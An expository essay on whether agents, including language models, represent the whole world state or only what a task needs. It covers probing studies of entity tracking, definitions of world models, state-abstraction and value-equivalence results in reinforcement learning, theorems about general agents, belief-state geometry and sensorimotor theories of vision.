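# Do AI agents represent the whole state of the world, or only what the task needs?

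## World state, representation and probes

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person cooking, a robot vacuum cleaner or a program that plays a board game. An internal representation is a pattern inside the agent that carries information about those surroundings. Researchers disagree about how much an agent has to represent to act well. One view is that acting well depends on a full internal picture of the situation, which the agent keeps up to date. Another is that the agent holds only the few facts its task requires and looks up or works out anything else as needed. Psychologists and philosophers of perception argued about this long before computer scientists could test it on artificial neural networks, where researchers can record and change every internal number.

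### Objects in boxes

Take a text about seven boxes, numbered 0 to 6. The apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, a clock and a jar in Box 2, and each of the other four boxes holds one object. Three changes follow. Somebody puts a watch into Box 1, takes the jar out of Box 2, and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The text then breaks off at "Box 1 contains the", and the reader has to continue it. The right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, introduced this kind of task for language models, which are networks that continue a text by predicting its next piece. The instance here comes from Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*

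We can ask separately how much of the situation a reader of this text encodes and when the reader works it out. After the last change, eight objects lie in the boxes, and the reader may have encoded the location of all eight or only the contents of Box 1. A *complete representation* is an internal encoding from which one could recover every part of the situation, whatever the task. A *task-specific* or *sparse* representation keeps only what the current task needs. The reader may update a *running state* after each sentence, before anyone asks about it, or may wait for the question and then go back through the sentences, which is *on-demand computation*.

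Knowing which parts of the world a model represents does not tell us when it computes them. Someone told at the start that only Box 1 matters can keep a running list of its contents and ignore the other six boxes, while someone who must report on all seven boxes at the end can work out the whole list at that point. Tang and colleagues test two hypotheses that each combine an answer about what is represented with an answer about when. In the first, the model builds up the state of all the boxes as it processes the text from left to right. In the second, it gathers the facts about the queried box once the query appears. This pairing is partly justified because the query comes last in their texts, so the model cannot have kept a running record of the queried box alone. An agent given its goal at the start can keep such a record, so an experiment may show what that agent represents without showing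 when it computes it.

The *world state* is the set of all facts about an environment at one moment that bear on what can happen next. For the boxes, it is the list of where each object is. A *state abstraction* is a rule for merging world states that a given purpose never requires telling apart. An *observation* is what the agent receives at one step, which here is one sentence. The *history* is the sequence of observations so far, along with any actions the agent has taken. The *context* is the text or other input available to a model when it produces its next output.

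In the box task, the context contains the whole history, which determines the world state exactly, even facts that no sentence mentions, such as that Box 0 is now empty. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, count such inferences among the things that understanding a story requires. Because the history stays in the context, the model does not have to work out anything until it is needed. A robot that sees one room at a time and keeps no recording has to work things out as it goes. Where its observations leave the world state uncertain, the most it can have is a *belief state*, a probability distribution over world states given everything it has observed.

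### Where a transformer keeps information

These language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*. Interpretability researchers mostly describe this process in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which every token position has a *residual stream*, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

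A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads compute something from the streams at the current position and at earlier ones, and add the result to the current stream. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then computes something from the current stream alone and adds that too. With zᵢ for the stream at position i, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the steps as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

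zᵢ ← zᵢ + Σₕ Hₕ(zᵢ; z₁, …, zᵢ)

zᵢ ← zᵢ + MLP(zᵢ)

The sum runs over the attention heads h of the layer. Because each component only adds to the stream, its output can influence any later component, even one many layers further up, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out. Information flows only forwards through the text, so the activations at "watch", and anything the model encodes in them, cannot depend on a question that comes only at the end.

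Older recurrent networks pass a fixed-size vector from each word to the next, and everything they remember has to fit in that vector. Transformers don't have this limit. When a transformer reaches "Box 1 contains the", an attention head at the last position can still fetch information from the streams at "peach" and "watch". A transformer could therefore hold the whole state of the boxes without any single vector containing all of it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that a measurement meant to capture all the information passing from input to output has to include the vectors of all tokens at some layer. The last token's vector is enough only at the last layer.

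### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about the world from a model's activations. Between 2016 and 2019, they used probes mainly to test whether a layer's activations contained grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the work of those years produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and that deciding what follows from its presence still takes care.

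Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the method a formal shape. Let f be the model and f_l(x) its activations at layer l for an input x. The probe is a second function g that maps f_l(x) to some property z. For the boxes, a researcher would proceed like this:

1. Write a program that generates many box texts and records the true place of every object in each.
2. Run the model on every text, and save the residual stream at one layer and one position together with the true answer to a question such as "which box holds the watch?"
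3. Train g on these pairs, leaving the model's own weights untouched.
4. Test g on texts that played no part in its training.

Tang and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each layer at the last token before the answer, the word "the". For each of 100 possible objects, a *global* probe outputs the object's box or "not present". With eight options, guessing succeeds about 12% of the time. A *local* probe outputs only whether the object is in the queried box, so guessing succeeds half the time. A *mention* probe outputs whether the text has named the object at all. If the global probes succeed, the representation at that position covers the world state broadly, whereas if only the local probes succeed, it is specific to the task.

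Raw scores are misleading here because at most three of the 100 objects share a box, so a local probe that always output "absent" would be right at least 97% of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on only the objects that the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on program code, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on that measure, while the local probes came close to 0.9. The global accuracy is still well above chance, but I would not read much into the difference. Objects in the queried box could account for part of it, since the local information already shows where they are.

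Objects that nobody moves cause a similar problem. When no operation affects the queried box, a model can answer correctly by copying the opening description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) therefore splits its results by the number of operations that affect the box. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, most of the accuracy in an influential 2021 probing study came from trivial cases.

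Another comparison runs the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. Belinkov reports that probes recover a good deal even from random features, presumably because a random mixture of the input words still contains information about them. We can therefore attribute to training only the margin by which the probe does better on the trained model than on the untrained copy.

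### Linear probes, non-linear probes and control tasks

A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the activation vector h for each possible answer, Ah + b, and outputs the answer with the highest sum. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer between the activations and these sums, computing W₂ · ReLU(W₁h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the activations hold two yes-or-no facts, and the researcher wants to know whether exactly one of them is true. A weighted sum of the two facts can't determine this. A probe with a hidden layer can, but it does some of the computation itself instead of only reading the answer from the activations.

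Specialists have argued over whether to use simple or powerful probes. Belinkov recounts the case for the most powerful probe available, which is that it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold about a property. But in the boxes example, the text already fixes the place of every object, and processing cannot add information to it, so a perfect decoder would succeed on the raw words without any network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from an encoding that loses nothing. If a model has worked out the state rather than merely stored the sentences, the probe has less left to compute. That favours simple probes, although they can miss facts that a model encodes in a complicated way.

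Hewitt and Liang also devised a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For a grammatical task such as labelling parts of speech, they build a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. No grammar connects the words to these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was almost equally accurate on parts of speech, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

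*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind control tasks, that random labels leave nothing for the representation to contribute. It does so after a probing method that did well on other tests of selectivity did worst on the control-task test. Belinkov's reservation matters more for world states. Random labels for words suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences, and the location of the watch depends on the entire text rather than on the word "watch".

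Newer work designs controls around the shortcuts a probe could use in a particular dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation vector from one run of a model into another will succeed. Vectors from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest scored higher than the shuffled control. For the boxes, a comparable control might assign each object a random box and keep it the same in every text, so that a probe could learn the assignment from the object's name without any information about the story.

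### What a probe leaves open

Even a selective probe, tested on fresh texts, shows only that a fact can be decoded from the model's activations, and the model may not use that fact. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Belinkov describes experimental evidence for this concern. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still predict the property from the models' activations.

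Failure is harder to interpret than success. A probe can fail because the fact is absent, but also because the researcher read the wrong layer or the wrong token, or because the model encodes the fact in a form that the probe cannot extract. Tang and colleagues guarded against a bad choice of token by trying the other words of the query and the full stop before it; "the" worked best. A check of this sort covers single vectors. It does not exclude a state spread over many positions, with each object's place encoded near its own latest mention, and a separate search of the phrases that describe the changes is needed for that. (Tang and colleagues made such a search for the boxes that each change affected, and found no updated contents there.)

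A probe may also fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. A model trained on the game of Othello encoded each piece as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly because these labels switch colors every turn, although the model had encoded the whole board.

### Interventions

Researchers test whether a model uses a decodable fact by changing the activations and watching the output. Millière and Buckner base this practice on the interventionist account of causation, in which X directly causes Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. Such an intervention requires researchers to predict beforehand how the output will change, because almost any large disturbance will spoil a model's output, and a spoiled output shows little except that the model was damaged.

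One method is to shift the activations along the direction a linear probe found, so that the probe's answer changes from "Box 1" to "Box 3", and check whether the model's answer also changes. *Activation patching* takes the new values from another run. A researcher runs the model on the box text and on a version in which the watch goes into Box 3, then copies the residual stream at one position and layer from the second run into the first and lets the first run continue. If the model's answer for Box 1 no longer includes the watch but still includes the peach and the apple, the copied activations carried information that the model used to place the watch.

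Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Radford and co-workers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activation of a single neuron in the network followed the sentiment of the text. Fixing the neuron at zero made the network write negative continuations, and fixing it at one produced positive ones.

An intervention that has no effect is as ambiguous as a failed probe, because a model may store the same fact in several places. Li and colleagues note that, in the Othello model, editing the last token at a single layer worked less well than editing it at several, probably because unedited information from earlier positions reached the later layers.

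### When a network has a world model

Researchers use the term *world model* for an internal representation of the state of a world, of how that world changes, or of both. Li and colleagues restrict themselves to the state and propose criteria that an experimenter can check. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is the real living room. An observation function α, the camera, turns it into input X, and the network turns X into output Y, the commands to the motors. Cut the network in two at some layer, so that f₁ leads from X to the activations Z and f₂ leads from Z to Y. The network contains a world model M, say the robot's position on a floor plan, if there are two functions φ and g such that, for every state w of the world,

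φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Here φ simplifies the room directly into the floor plan, and g is a probe that reads the floor plan off the activations. Their outputs must match, at least approximately. Both functions must also come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for g. Without that restriction, any network would pass, since one could take an arbitrary g and call its output a model.

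Simplicity alone does not exclude trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add two conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute M directly from the input. For example, a linear function of word co-occurrence counts can roughly recover some social and geographical facts, so finding geography in a language model's activations does not by itself show that the network learned it. Similarly, by a theorem of Floris Takens, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough, under mild conditions, to reconstruct the state of an n-dimensional system, so a history of poor observations can contain the full state before any network processes it.

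Under the other condition, a world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function could compute M from the output Y. For example, if the task is to report the sentiment of a text, we would expect the activations to encode sentiment.

For the boxes, the output condition separates broad from narrow coverage. At the last token, the model outputs scores for possible next words, and the objects in Box 1 should score high. A representation of Box 1's contents at that point therefore nearly restates the answer and would probably not count as emergent. A representation of all seven boxes would count, because the answer about Box 1 leaves out the other six.

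Li and colleagues consider separately whether the network uses a world model. A world model is *causal* if its value determines some varying aspect of the output, as the sentiment neuron determined the tone of a review, and *causally complete* if it determines the output entirely. So a representation of Box 1 alone could be causally complete for a question about Box 1 while omitting most of the world state. The definition also allows g to read activations from any position, including those the model computes after the question appears.

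The definition also does not depend on how well a system performs. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that such a program has a model of the game. Conversely, a network can have a world model that explains only part of what it does, with rough rules of thumb accounting for the rest. They also allow for *local* world models, which hold for some subset of world states, such as texts about one narrow domain. They suspect that nobody will find more than this in general-purpose systems.

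## What an agent must represent to predict and to act well

In Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's account, whether a network has a world model depends on φ, the function that simplifies the world, which the experimenter chooses. Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards, has a principled way to choose φ, based on which differences between world states an agent can ignore without predicting worse or getting less reward.

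### Three levels of state abstraction

An environment in reinforcement learning consists of states s, actions a, a reward R(s, a), and a transition function T(s′|s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A state abstraction φ maps every state to an abstract state, merging s₁ and s₂ whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, unified the merging rules that researchers had proposed, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* reviews five types of rule from that scheme. Three of them matter here, and their definitions come from Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), who also test all three in language models in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*.

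A *model-irrelevant* abstraction merges two states only if every action a earns the same reward in both and leads to each abstract state x with the same probability:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′|s₁, a) = Σ T(s′|s₂, a),

where both sums run over the states s′ that φ assigns to x. An agent that keeps this much can predict rewards and abstract states any number of steps ahead. It throws away only details that never affect either, such as the colour of a box when no action or reward depends on colour. The name is confusing. It means that the differences between merged states are irrelevant to a model of the environment.

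A *Q∗-irrelevant* abstraction merges two states only if Q∗(s₁, a) = Q∗(s₂, a) for every action a. Q∗(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The abstraction discards what will happen next and keeps only the value of each action, so the agent can still tell a slightly worse action from a disastrous one.

A *π∗-irrelevant* abstraction merges two states only if the optimal policy π∗, which gives the best action in each state, gives the same action for both. It also discards the values. If something blocks the best action, an agent that has kept only this abstraction can't tell which action is second best.

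The second rule permits every merger that the first permits, because states with the same rewards and transitions have the same values. Likewise, two states share a best action if each action has the same value in both, as long as the policy breaks ties consistently.

Suppose a key, a coin and a ring each lie in box A or box B. There are 2³ = 8 arrangements. Counting the objects in A reduces them to four classes, and noting only whether A is empty reduces them to two. The agent's task is to empty A and then close it. The action "move" shifts a randomly chosen object from A to B and costs 1 point, even if A is already empty. "Close" ends the task and earns 10 points if A is empty, otherwise nothing. Without any discount for later rewards, the values are:

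| Objects in A | Arrangements | Value of "move" | Value of "close" | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 | close |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0 | move |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 0 | move |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 0 | move |

In this task the count is a model-irrelevant abstraction, because it determines the rewards and a move lowers it by one whichever objects are in the box. Knowing whether A is empty is enough to choose the best action but not to compute the action values, since each move carries a penalty and three objects take more moves to clear than one. If moves carried no penalty, "move" would be worth 10 in every row, and a Q∗-irrelevant abstraction could merge the last three rows. An agent that merged them could not predict whether the next move will empty the box.

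Suppose the agent gains the action "move the key to box B", which also subtracts 1 point. If A holds only the key, this action brings the count to zero and has a value of 9. If A holds only the coin, the count stays at one and the action's value is 8. The count starts at one in both cases, so the agent cannot predict the action's result or value from the count alone. Although the boxes haven't changed, an agent with such an action for each of the three objects must distinguish all eight arrangements to predict the results of its actions or to value them. To act optimally, it still needs to know only whether A is empty, because moving a named object is never better than moving a random one.

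Li, Cao and Cheung use a similar example to show that a task can reveal which level a network keeps only if the levels differ in that task. When the best action depends on the position of every object, recovering every position with a probe doesn't show whether the network has a general model of the boxes or a representation used only to choose the next action.

### Value equivalence

The three levels concern which states an agent has to keep apart. How accurate its model of change has to be is the subject of Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model here is a pair m = (r, p) of predicted rewards and predicted transition probabilities. An agent uses it to improve its estimates of how good states are. It starts from some function v that gives each state a number, and for a policy π it computes

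𝒯π[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

the expected reward of the next action A plus the estimate for the next state S′, which a factor γ below one discounts. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same result for every π in Π and every v in V. Within those sets, the agent loses nothing by using one model instead of the other, even if one of them is wrong about the world.

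Suppose a faulty model of the box task assumes that the key always leaves box A last, while the real "move" takes a random object. The model gives exactly the right results for any function that depends only on the count, but it fails for a function that is 1 when the key is in A and 0 otherwise. When A holds the key and the coin, the expected value of this function after a real move is ½, while the faulty model gives 1. Adding that one function to V rules the model out.

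Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens generally. As Π and V grow, the set of value-equivalent models can only shrink, and when they include all policies and all functions, only the true model remains. They also prove that with |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the value-equivalent transition functions form a set of dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − mk). For eight states and two actions, an unconstrained transition function has 7 × 8 × 2 = 112 free numbers. If V contains only the functions of a four-valued count, then k is 4, and two independent policies leave up to 8 × (16 − 8) = 64 of those numbers free. With the same two policies and eight independent functions, none are free.

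This matters because agents have limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues show that fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can produce a model that gets the values wrong, even when a model of the same size could get them right. The closest overall fit may use the model's capacity on details that never matter. They argue that the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), also criticizes the classical methods for ignoring what the model is for. The idea has become part of the field's general outlook. For example, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

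### Agents that cope with changed conditions

An agent that faces broad demands might need a rich model of the world, even if a narrow model is enough for narrower demands. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an early attempt to prove something like this in a 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their proof is weaker than the title suggests. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. Even a regulator that always does the same thing meets that condition.

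Richens and Everitt prove a sharper result about agents that keep performing well when conditions change. They model the environment as a *causal Bayesian network*, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Conditions change through *local interventions*, each of which replaces the value v of a variable with f(v), for instance by fixing the variable at a constant. A change can also be a random mixture of such interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain. Its *regret* δ is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

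The proof needs two further assumptions. The decision must not influence the parts of the environment that determine the utility, which fits diagnosis or prediction but excludes navigation. The best decision must also depend on the environment's distribution, since otherwise adapting would be trivial. Suppose both hold and the agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions. Then, except in finely tuned environments, its decisions determine the causal diagram over all direct and indirect causes of the utility, together with their joint probabilities. If the agent only keeps its regret below δ, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow linearly in δ when δ is small. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions.

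To extract the model, Richens and Everitt look for mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. In the simplest case the agent chooses between two decisions and observes nothing. Let Δ(σ) be the expected advantage of the first decision over the second under intervention σ, and mix two interventions that favour different decisions, σ₁ with probability q and σ₂ with probability 1 − q. An optimal agent switches where

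qΔ(σ₁) + (1 − q)Δ(σ₂) = 0.

We know the utility function, so we can choose a σ₂ that fixes every direct cause of the utility and calculate Δ(σ₂). The switching point then gives Δ(σ₁), which depends on the unknown probabilities. Repeating this with many interventions lets us recover the probabilities and, from them, the arrows.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To judge those patients well without trial and error, the doctor has to know how treatment, diseases and symptoms are causally connected. The doctor needs this causal model even though only the conditions have changed, not the task. But the model needs to include only the causes of the utility, however robust the agent is. The theorem also assumes that the agent is robust to interventions on every environment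 variable, which is far more than anyone could test on a real system. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They present their result as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an agent can use the world itself as its model. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent can reach any state from any other and sees the full state. It is deterministic and receives a goal along with the history.

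A simple goal asks for a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential* goal strings n simple goals together, and n is its *depth*. A *composite* goal offers a choice of several sequential goals, any of which will do. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every composite goal of depth up to n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it).

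Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a robot can open a stuck lid with probability 0.7 per pull and can always shut it again. We do not know the 0.7 and want to extract it from the robot's choices:

1. Give the robot an either-or goal. One way to achieve it is to turn left first and then make ten pulls of which at most k open the lid. The other is to turn right first and then make ten pulls of which more than k open it.
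2. Look only at which way the robot turns first.
3. Raise k until the robot first turns left.

With k = 6, the first option succeeds with probability 0.35, so a perfect robot turns right. With k = 7, it succeeds with probability 0.62, so the robot turns left. The procedure therefore estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65. Ten pulls correspond to a depth of 21, for which the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.145 if δ = 0. For a robot that achieves only half the best possible success rate, the maximum error is 0.205 at the same depth and about 0.02 at a depth of 2,001. So even an imperfect agent has to encode accurate probabilities if it can handle long enough goals. It may still leave out rare transitions, because the error can be large relative to a small P.

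The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach at the next step without encoding any transition probability. It only needs to know which action makes the goal most likely, not how likely. If all actions have the same effects, any choice is optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every probability from 0 to 1.

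The proof also doesn't apply to an agent with a single long-term goal, but for a different reason. It derives probabilities from how an agent's choices change with its goal, and this agent's goal never changes. If a robot only ever has to open the lid, pulling repeatedly is optimal whether each pull works 70% of the time or 7%, so the robot needs only a π∗-irrelevant abstraction.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With 500 steps and goals up to depth 10, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. With 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the procedure still worked. These agents planned with an explicit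 learned model, which the procedure recovered from their choices. The experiment therefore shows that extraction is possible in practice, but not whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

The theorem also establishes less about internal representation than the paper's title might suggest. It concerns a model of how the world changes, not a record of its present state, which the agent observes directly. The transition probabilities are recovered from the agent's responses to many different goals, so while it pursues any one of them, its activations might hold only what that goal needs. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

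Their result and the one about changed conditions require an agent to know different things. Suppose two variables X and Y change together at each step, and one causes the other. The transition probabilities usually fit either causal direction equally well. An agent can therefore pursue every goal optimally without knowing which variable causes the other, but it needs to know the causal direction when someone intervenes on one of them.

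*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below ½. At δ = ½ an agent's choices may reveal nothing, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options always reaches at least half of the best possible success rate. Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, simpler choices are enough, such as "r successes in a row or s failures in a row". If the agent chooses the first, then pʳ is at least about as large as (1 − p)ˢ, where p is the probability of success.

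Cifuentes extends the result to agents that cannot see the state, even those that receive the same observation at every step. Such an agent would still have to know the transition probabilities. This is possible because the goals refer to the real states and have no deadline. Once it has chosen the more probable option, an agent that moves at random achieves goals like the lid goal as often as any other agent, and its knowledge shows only in that first choice. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. It may also fail if slow success counts for less.

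### Belief states

An agent that sees only part of the state can have at most a belief state, its probabilities for the possible world states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, investigated whether networks trained only to predict the next token form such beliefs. Their data come from *hidden Markov models*, processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Write the belief as a row of probabilities η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entries give the probability of emitting token x while moving from one hidden state to another. After token x, the new belief is

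η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A process with three hidden states shows what this involves. State S₀ always emits 0 and leads to S₁, which always emits 1 and leads to Sᵣ. Sᵣ emits 0 or 1 at random and leads back to S₀. An observer who knows these rules but not the starting state begins with a probability of ⅓ for each. If the first token is a 1, it came from S₁ with certainty or from Sᵣ by a coin toss, so the process is now in Sᵣ with probability ⅔ and in S₀ with probability ⅓. Continuing in this way gives:

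| Tokens seen | Belief (S₀, S₁, Sᵣ) | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓, 0, ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¾ |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 0 |

The first, fourth and fifth rows give the same prediction for the next token. A system that had to predict one token and then stop could merge them, but a system that carries only a fixed summary from one token to the next can't, because the three rows give different predictions one step later. Transformers also have to keep predicting, but they can look back at earlier tokens, so the mathematics alone doesn't require them to keep the beliefs separate at every position. Shai and colleagues still expected them to do so.

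Shai and colleagues' main test used another three-state process, called Mess3, which emits the tokens A, B and C. The probabilities of the three states add up to 1, so the belief after each possible context can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each token shifts the belief by its own rule, which maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Over many tokens, this produces copies within copies, forming a fractal. They could calculate this pattern before looking inside any network.

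Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences. They fitted a linear probe b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the residual stream after the last layer and b is the correct belief for the same context. Plotted in the triangle, the probe's outputs closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. They also fitted the probe to beliefs shuffled among the contexts, which keeps the fractal as a target but breaks its link with the activations. This probe mapped every context to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure.

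In Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities already reflect the distances between beliefs, so the pattern could arise just from predicting the next token. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. A linear probe of the last layer could not recover these states, but a probe of all the layers together could. Distances between the represented beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had kept distinctions that it did not need for the next token, but it seems to have dropped them just before the output, so a probe of only the last layer would have missed them.

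These networks are tiny, and the processes they predict have only a handful of hidden states. In an earlier online post with the same title as the paper, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how the result carries over to large language models. When they wrote the post, they had tested only whether the beliefs can be read out, not whether the network updates them by the rule above. Full belief states would also be very large for natural language, which has far more hidden variables than Mess3, because they assign a probability to every combination of the variables' values. A large model presumably has to approximate them, and the theory of optimal prediction does not determine which distinctions it will lose.

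### How the requirement grows

These results suggest that what an agent must represent depends on the range of goals and predictions it has to handle. An agent with one goal in a stable, visible world may need only a few distinctions between states. As more policies and value functions are added, fewer simplified models remain adequate. An agent needs the transition probabilities to achieve long and varied goals, the causal links behind those probabilities to handle changed conditions, and a belief state to predict everything that may follow from partial observations. These requirements add up to a complete representation only if every fact about the world bears on some goal or prediction that the agent has to get right.

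An agent may also need to represent more than the current state of the world. A robot that must open the lid exactly seven times and then leave it shut has to track how many times it has opened it, although that number doesn't affect how the lid will behave. Similarly, a reader of the seven-box text who might be asked where the watch was two sentences ago has to remember more than what each box holds now.

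## Sensorimotor and enactive accounts of perception

In the theorem about agents with many goals, the agent sees the full state of its environment at every step. Richens and colleagues do not ask how much of that state the agent stores. Some theorists of perception think an agent could store very little, because it can always look again. They developed this idea to oppose the view that vision builds a detailed internal model.

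### Vision as model building

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the best-known version of the model-building view in his 1982 book *Vision*. He divided vision into stages. The visual system first extracts edges and other sudden changes in brightness from the image on the retina. It then works out the distance and slant of each visible surface relative to the viewer. Finally, it describes the shapes of objects in coordinates fixed to the objects, so that the description of a cup stays the same when the viewer moves. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, place Marr in a wider classical tradition in which such representations stand in for the environment, and reasoning and planning operate on them even when the things they represent are absent.

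Even Marr's final description would be incomplete, because it covers the surfaces and shapes in view but not, for example, the contents of a closed box. His critics hold that people build much less than this and still see perfectly well.

### Seeing as a skill

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, treat seeing as a way of exploring the world. Their central notion is the *sensorimotor contingency*, a lawful relation between an agent's movements and the resulting changes in its sensory input. To illustrate this, they imagine engineers steering a remote-controlled vessel around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The lights and dials in the control room no longer make sense, but the engineers can work out which signals come from the cameras and which lever moves the vessel by pressing buttons and watching how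 the readings change.

O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position, because nothing about a nerve signal in itself makes it visual. Sight differs from hearing in how the signals change when the body moves. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eyes turn, expands when the person walks forwards, and disappears when they blink. Blinking has no effect on sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and reaching the other.

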